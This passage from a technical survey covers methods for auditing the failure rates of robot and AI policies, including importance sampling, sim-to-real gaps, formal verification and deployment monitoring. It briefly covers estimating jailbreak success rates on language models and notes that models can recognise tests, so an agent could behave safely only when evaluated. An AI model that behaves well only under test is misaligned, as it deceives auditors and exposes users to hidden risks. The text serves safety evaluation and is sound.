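One solution is to alter the distribution of disturbances only in states where disturbances matter. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a network that takes the current state and returns a distribution of disturbances for the next step. In states where a disturbance makes little difference, the network can leave the distribution almost unchanged, so those steps barely affect the episode's importance weight. Training repeatedly replaces members of a pool of simulated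 episodes with better ones, favouring episodes that are likely and close to failure, and adjusts the network to make similar episodes more common.

They compared it with random sampling and with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a simple proposal to the samples that matter most. Their version used the same distribution of disturbances in every state. Each estimate used 50,000 episodes, and the table gives the average absolute relative error over ten estimates.

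| System | True probability | Random sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 in 100,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 in 100,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 in 100,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 in 100,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way and missed the failures on the other side. The estimates averaged 54% below the true probability and varied by only about five percentage points, so an auditor would have had no reason to doubt them. The state-dependent proposal pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it covered both sides. On the F-16, this proposal learned to add error to the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up,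 which delayed the manoeuvre.

The "true" probabilities come from ten million random episodes each. For the pendulum, those episodes produced only about 200 failures, which gives a relative error of 7%, so the test can't distinguish an error of 6% from zero. The pendulum and the car used hand-written controllers, so these results are better evidence about the sampling method than about how learned policies fail.

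### Generating failures with a diffusion model

A more flexible generator can represent several kinds of failure at once. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample in small steps. Each sample is a full sequence of disturbances, and the model takes a requested safety margin as an input.

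Training starts with ordinary random disturbances. In each round, the model generates disturbance sequences intended to produce margins between the current threshold and failure, and the simulator measures the resulting margins. The method then tightens the threshold, usually to the median of those measured margins, and retrains the model on all the sequences so far that meet the previous threshold. This continues until the threshold reaches failure.

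The researchers tested the model on five problems against adaptive stress testing and a cross-entropy method that could represent two regions. They measured *coverage*, the share of 1,000 real failures from random sampling that had a generated failure close by. For a simulated lunar lander, the results were:

| Method | Generated episodes that fail | Coverage of real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
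| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy | 0% | None |

Adaptive stress testing produced more failures, but nearly all of them were alike, because its objective favors such failures. They would be a poor basis for estimating p, so an auditor who compared only failure rates would choose the wrong method.

Measuring coverage took two billion random episodes, or 520 days of computing on one processor core, because the lander fails about once in 1.8 million episodes. An auditor who could run that many episodes wouldn't need another method. The experiment also generates failures without estimating their probability. To estimate it, the auditor would have to weight each generated sequence, which requires the sequence's density under the diffusion model.

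### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have recently adapted both subset simulation and importance sampling to language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model corresponds to the policy, a complete output to a trajectory, and a harmful output to a violation.

SCARCE, a method from Wang and colleagues, replaces the hand-written score in subset simulation with one learned from labelled examples. The learned score measures how close a case lies to known failures in a network's internal representation. In a test on a handwritten-digit classifier with a true error rate of about 0.40%, SCARCE's estimate was almost exactly that, while ordinary subset simulation's was 0.96%.

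For language models, the researchers estimated how often users obtain harmful answers with prompts designed to defeat the safety training. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The rarity in this test was partly artificial, because the attacks succeeded in 5–25% of attempts and the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users. For another style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the method with new labelled data.

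SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee, but it protects against estimates that are too high. If the estimates at each stage aren't too high on average, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An auditor can divide the final estimate by 20 to get a lower bound on p, and use it to reject a system but not to show that one is safe.

Yang and colleagues use importance sampling. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often and then samples from the copy. Both models assign a probability to every token, so each output's weight is easy to calculate as a product over its tokens. Since the rare output may never occur early in training, they reward a related signal that is always available, such as the probability of a target word at each position. A penalty for departing from the original model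 discourages the copy from producing the rare output in only one way.

They tested the method mainly on whether a chosen token appears in a short output, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. On 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, about 1,100 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million. Random sampling needed about 92 million samples. Even including the compute used to train the copy, the method needed about 950 times less compute than random sampling. For a more common event, with a probability of 0.26%, training the copy meant the method needed about 60 times more compute than random sampling.

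The researchers chose these events because they could calculate reference probabilities from the model's own token probabilities, even when the token never appeared. This calculation doesn't work for an event such as an agent deleting important data. Penalizing such an event also requires a training signal that covers every way the deletion could happen, because the penalty can't recover any that the signal leaves out.

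## When deployment differs from the tested conditions

Every bound in the previous sections assumes that deployed episodes come from the tested conditions. Suppose that 99% of them do, and the other 1% take place on wet floors, which the audit never included. If half of the wet-floor episodes are violations, the overall violation probability is

$$0.99\,p + 0.01\times 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.5\%,$$

where p is the violation probability under the tested conditions. More testing reduces the uncertainty about p but has no effect on the second term. After 10,000 clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.03%, or 300 violations in a million episodes. A fleet that meets wet floors this often should expect about 5,000 or more.

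An auditor who knows nothing about how the policy behaves on wet floors must allow for a violation in every wet-floor episode, so the bound on the overall violation rate becomes about 1.03%. Nearly all of that bound comes from the share of wet-floor episodes, which the auditor has to estimate from other evidence, such as records of the buildings where the robots will work.

The problem is milder if the test includes every deployed condition but in the wrong proportions. If no condition is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployed violation probability is at most rp, because no importance-sampling weight exceeds r. For example, if wet floors make up 1% of test episodes and 5% of deployed ones, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%.

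### Adding noise and changing the task

GS and colleagues tested their 12 policies under changed conditions, running 10,000 episodes in each setting. They added Gaussian or uniform noise to the observations, the actions or both, at 0.05 and 0.10 of each quantity's range. They also applied bounded perturbations that they call adversarial. For the car alone, they changed the mass and friction, delayed the actions and altered the layout.

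The table gives failure percentages for the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies with the largest Gaussian noise, again with a budget of 100.

| Task | Noise | Missed goal | Over budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | None | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Point | Actions | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Point | Observations | 62.0 | 15.2 | 67.4 |
| Car | None | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Car | Actions | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
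| Car | Observations | 80.1 | 14.2 | 83.4 |
| Ant | None | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Ant | Actions | 36.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Ant | Observations | 92.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 |

Action noise made almost no difference to the two driving policies, probably because the resulting errors show up in their observations and can be corrected. Noisy observations remove that ability. Most of the extra failures they caused were missed goals, but the Point robot also went over budget seven times as often.

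On Ant, no episode went over budget under observation noise, as with the unconstrained PPO policy described earlier. The robot was no longer running, so its mean cost fell from 30 to 2.4 and its return from 2,863 to −56.

Changes to the car's physics had little effect. With mass and friction between 75% and 125% of their normal values, the failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%. In GS and colleagues' tables, the policy passed in seven of the nine settings with delayed actions and in none of the three without a delay. These results contradict their statement that the policy is unreliable when its actions are delayed. Averaged over three levels of action noise, a five-step delay lowered the failure rate from 4.7% to 4.1%, but it also lowered the return.

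New layouts had a much larger effect. The failure rate rose from 4.6% to 18.9% on "mild" layouts and to 15.8% on "hard" ones. For the unconstrained PPO policy, the share of episodes over budget rose from 20% to 91% on the mild layouts and to 68% on the hard ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a policy that passes on "hard" layouts will also pass on "mild" ones.

### An attack weaker than random noise

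The perturbations called adversarial barely affected the Point policy. Its failure rate stayed between 2.7% and 3.1% at every level up to 0.06, so the policy passed in all nine settings.

This is weak evidence of how well the policy would resist a real attacker. The same policy failed in 25% of episodes under uniform observation noise of only 0.05. If the noise and attack levels use the same scale, an attacker who may shift each reading by up to 0.06 could add that noise, so the worst attack within this limit must cause at least 25% of episodes to fail. Either the scales differ or the tested attack was far from the worst case. GS and colleagues describe no procedure for finding damaging perturbations. A stronger test would search for them, as adaptive stress testing does.

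### Between and beyond the tested settings

GS and colleagues group the passing settings into a *certified operating region*. For the Point policy under Gaussian noise, this region contains the settings with perfect observations and action noise of 0, 0.05 or 0.10. The Bonferroni correction lets the auditor rely on all the bounds at once, but each bound applies only to the exact setting tested, even if a plot colours the space between tested settings.

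To cover the noise levels between those tested, the auditor has to assume a limit on how quickly the failure rate can change. The upper bounds for the three passing settings are 3.3% to 3.5%. To conclude that every level of action noise between them stays within the 5% threshold, the auditor must assume that the failure rate changes by no more than about 0.6 percentage points per 0.01 of noise. This is plausible for action noise because the measured rates are almost flat. For observation noise, the failure rate rises from 2.9% to 38.9% between levels 0 and 0.05, an average of 7.2 points per 0.01. The policy may tolerate a little observation noise, but the tests don't show how much.

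A finer grid leaves smaller gaps between tested settings, but the number of episodes needed grows quickly. Eleven levels each of action and observation noise make 121 settings, or 1.2 million episodes at 10,000 per setting. Six kinds of perturbation with 11 levels each make almost 1.8 million settings.

Alternatively, the auditor can draw a new noise level at random for each episode and calculate a single bound on the average failure rate over the whole range. However, that average can be low even if the policy fails often under a particular combination of conditions. The car passed when GS and colleagues drew its physical properties at random with a medium spread, but it failed when they fixed both mass and friction at 75%.

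Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, take a similar approach to starting states. They cover a continuous region with small boxes, draw box centres at random and run the system from each. If N runs are all safe, where

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

then with confidence 1 − β, the system leaves the covered region from at most a share ε of the centres. With ε = 1% and β = 5%, this takes 299 runs, the same number as for a violation probability of 1%. The boxes cover the whole region, but the remaining share ε could still contain a dangerous cluster of states. The guarantee also requires independent draws from the stated distribution.

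The results don't support claims about conditions outside the grid of tested conditions. For instance, GS and colleagues never combined delayed actions with a new layout, so the policy's behaviour with both is unknown. A constant sensor offset is a different condition from random sensor noise of the same size, because its errors don't cancel out over time.

### From simulation to physical robots

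The largest change in conditions usually comes when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the gap between the two as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator does not reproduce accurately.

Some simulators leave out a hazard. *Into My Arms* (2026) trained a robot to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. The simulator held the wheelchair in place, so some policies pushed hard against it to help position the person. On the physical robot, this would have tipped the chair over. Because the simulated chair couldn't tip, the tipping rate was zero and would have stayed zero over any number of episodes. The researchers fixed the problem by enlarging the chair's simulated outline, which taught the robot to avoid touching it.

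Success rates are also usually higher in simulation. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compares robot-arm policies on matched simulated and physical tasks, every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among paired episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot. One policy put an object in a bin on all nine simulated attempts but on only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

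The closest evidence on constrained policies comes from He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained a navigation policy with a limit on its tail average and ran it on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the robot, so failures became about six times as common.

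Violation rates may transfer from simulation to reality less well than success rates do. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with a physical Franka arm in 12 matched sets of conditions, with 30 episodes in each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. If the 12 sets are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is possible, but these data give an auditor no reason to rely on one. The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and they were trained without a cost constraint.

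One possible explanation is that a robot can't spill a cup it never reaches. In the simulated tests by Peng and colleagues, policies without task-specific training appeared safe in 78–83% of episodes, but they caused violations in 30–54% of the episodes in which they engaged with an object. If a policy reaches objects more or less often on the physical robot, its violation rate will change even if it handles them just as safely.

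Testing a policy in a second simulator is cheaper than testing it on a physical robot. *SPiDR* (2025) trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another that included effects missing from the first. On a racing task, only the paper's own training method still met the cost constraint. An auditor who tested the other policies only in the training simulator would have missed their failure.

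### Correcting a simulator with real episodes

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones, using a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the auditor runs N simulated episodes and n matched pairs, each with one real and one simulated episode from the same starting conditions. The estimate is

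$$\hat p_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i'),$$

where S and S′ are 1 for a simulated violation, Y is 1 for a real one, and all are 0 otherwise. Suppose 2% of 10,000 simulated episodes are violations, and 100 pairs contain five real violations and two simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 2% + 3% = 5%.

The method helps only if real and simulated outcomes usually agree. For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance of Y − S′ is the share of pairs that disagree, minus the square of the difference between the two rates. In *SO-101 Bench*, 9% to 44% of pairs disagreed, depending on the policy. At 44%, the variance is at least 0.34, because the rates never differed by more than 31 percentage points. Real outcomes alone have a variance of at most 0.25, so in that case the simulated episodes would make this simple estimate less precise.

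The simulator also does little to help rule out rare violations. The real violation probability can exceed the simulated one by at most the probability that a violation occurs in reality but not in simulation. If 100 pairs of simulated and real episodes include no such violation, the 95% upper bound on that probability is 2.95%. The auditor could get the same bound from the 100 real episodes alone if none had a violation.

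Another approach is to limit the effect of the mismatch mathematically. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) considers a policy that receives an estimate of the real system's properties as an extra input. Its expected cost in deployment is at most

$$d + L_c\,\epsilon,$$

where ε is the average error in that estimate and L_c limits how much each unit of error can add to the expected cost. With a budget of 25, L_c = 50 and ε = 0.2, the limit is 35. An auditor would need trustworthy values for both quantities, and the result still limits only the average cost. It also assumes that some setting of the simulator matches reality. No setting of a simulator with a fixed wheelchair would match a chair that can tip.

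### Proving safety for every state in a region

*Formal verification* uses a mathematical proof to cover every case in a chosen region, including those too rare to appear in a sample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about a whole trajectory.

For a single decision, the auditor specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe actions. In one example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The inputs are all the sensor readings within a given error of the true ones, and the unsafe action is driving forward. The auditor then proves that the policy never drives forward for any of those readings. The proof requires the network's weights but no model of the environment. It is therefore impossible in the case GS and colleagues consider, where the supplier keeps the weights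 secret and only returns an action for each observation.

Some verifiers search for an input that leads to an unsafe action and return it as a counterexample. Others calculate a range that is certain to contain every output the policy can produce for a given set of inputs. If the range includes no unsafe output, the policy is safe for all of those inputs. If it includes some, the result may be inconclusive, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one.

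Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units in the network both equal x, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. A verifier that tracks the range of each unit separately calculates an output range of −1 to 1. If outputs above 0.6 are unsafe, that range is too wide to prove safety. Splitting the inputs at x = 0.5 gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for each half, which is enough. With 20 inputs, however, halving the range of each creates about a million cases. Verification is NP-hard in general, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

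Marzari and colleagues also compare methods for mapping all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. On a small collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. Approximate methods took 0.3 to 13 seconds but found only about 90% of the unsafe inputs. On a harder task, the approximate methods took 1 to 11 minutes and found 79% to 90%.

Proving that no episode breaks a limit is harder still, because it requires a model of how the environment responds. The verifier starts with a set of states, calculates every action the policy might take and every state that could follow, and repeats this for each step. If the calculated set is too wide, the excess carries over to the next step. If each step adds 1% of excess width, the set is about 21,000 times too wide after 1,000 steps. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have no standard benchmarks for this problem and that scale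 is the main obstacle.

A successful proof would rule out even a failure like the one with overlapping hazard zones, if the region includes such layouts. But the proof applies only to the modelled environment. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a bound, with a stated confidence, on the simulator's error for every state and action. A verifier could allow for any next state within that bound of the simulator's prediction, but the sets would then grow even faster and the guarantee would again be statistical.

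He and colleagues sample states and, for each one, calculate every action that the policy could take if its observations were slightly wrong. Their "safety rate" is the share of sampled states in which all these actions provably keep a safe margin. It was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the physical robot, even though the success rate fell by eight points. In simulation, an unconstrained policy had a higher safety rate than a constrained one (98.4% versus 97.4%) but collided in more trials (15% versus 4%). Most states in an episode are far from danger, so a policy can have a high safety rate and still collide often.

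### Counting violations after deployment

A policy may also behave differently because it can tell a test from real use. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use with accuracy well above chance. An agent built on such a model could behave safely whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, the audit would find no violations, and the untested condition would cover all deployed episodes instead of 1% of them.

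Counting violations after deployment can reveal this problem, along with the others above. Suppose an audit found no violations in n episodes, and the first m deployed episodes contain k. If the violation probability hasn't changed, the k violations are equally likely to fall anywhere among the n + m episodes. The chance that all of them fall in deployment is

$$\binom{m}{k}\Big/\binom{n+m}{k} \approx \left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^{k}.$$

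Suppose there are 10,000 audited and 1,000 deployed episodes, all with the same risk of a violation. If there is one violation in total, the chance that it occurs in deployment is 9%. If there are two, the chance that both do is 0.8%. Two violations in deployment after none in the audit are therefore strong evidence that deployment is more dangerous than the test. In the wet-floor example, the first 1,000 deployed episodes would include at least two violations about 96% of the time. An operator who checks after every episode should use a confidence sequence instead.

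The operator should also record the conditions of each episode. About ten of those 1,000 episodes would take place on wet floors, and about five of the ten would include a violation, which would make the cause obvious.

Near misses can give an earlier warning. If 10% of 1,000 audited episodes came within a certain distance of the limit, about ten of the next 100 deployed episodes should too. If 30 do, the conditions have almost certainly changed, even if no episode has yet broken the limit.

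Lindemann and colleagues recommend combining verification before deployment with online verification, in which a monitor checks each trajectory as it unfolds. Some monitors also predict whether the rest of the episode will break the limit, so the robot can stop in time. The operator should count these stops as well as the violations, because a monitor can keep the violation count low while the policy gets into danger more often. Like the audit, a monitor calibrated on the audit's episodes relies on new episodes being similar to them, so it may miss the same hazards.

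The violation that first reveals a problem could injure someone. A developer can reduce this risk by starting with a few supervised robots and adding more while the violation count stays low. If the developer then updates the policy, the audit and the deployment count must both start again, because the earlier results are for the old policy.
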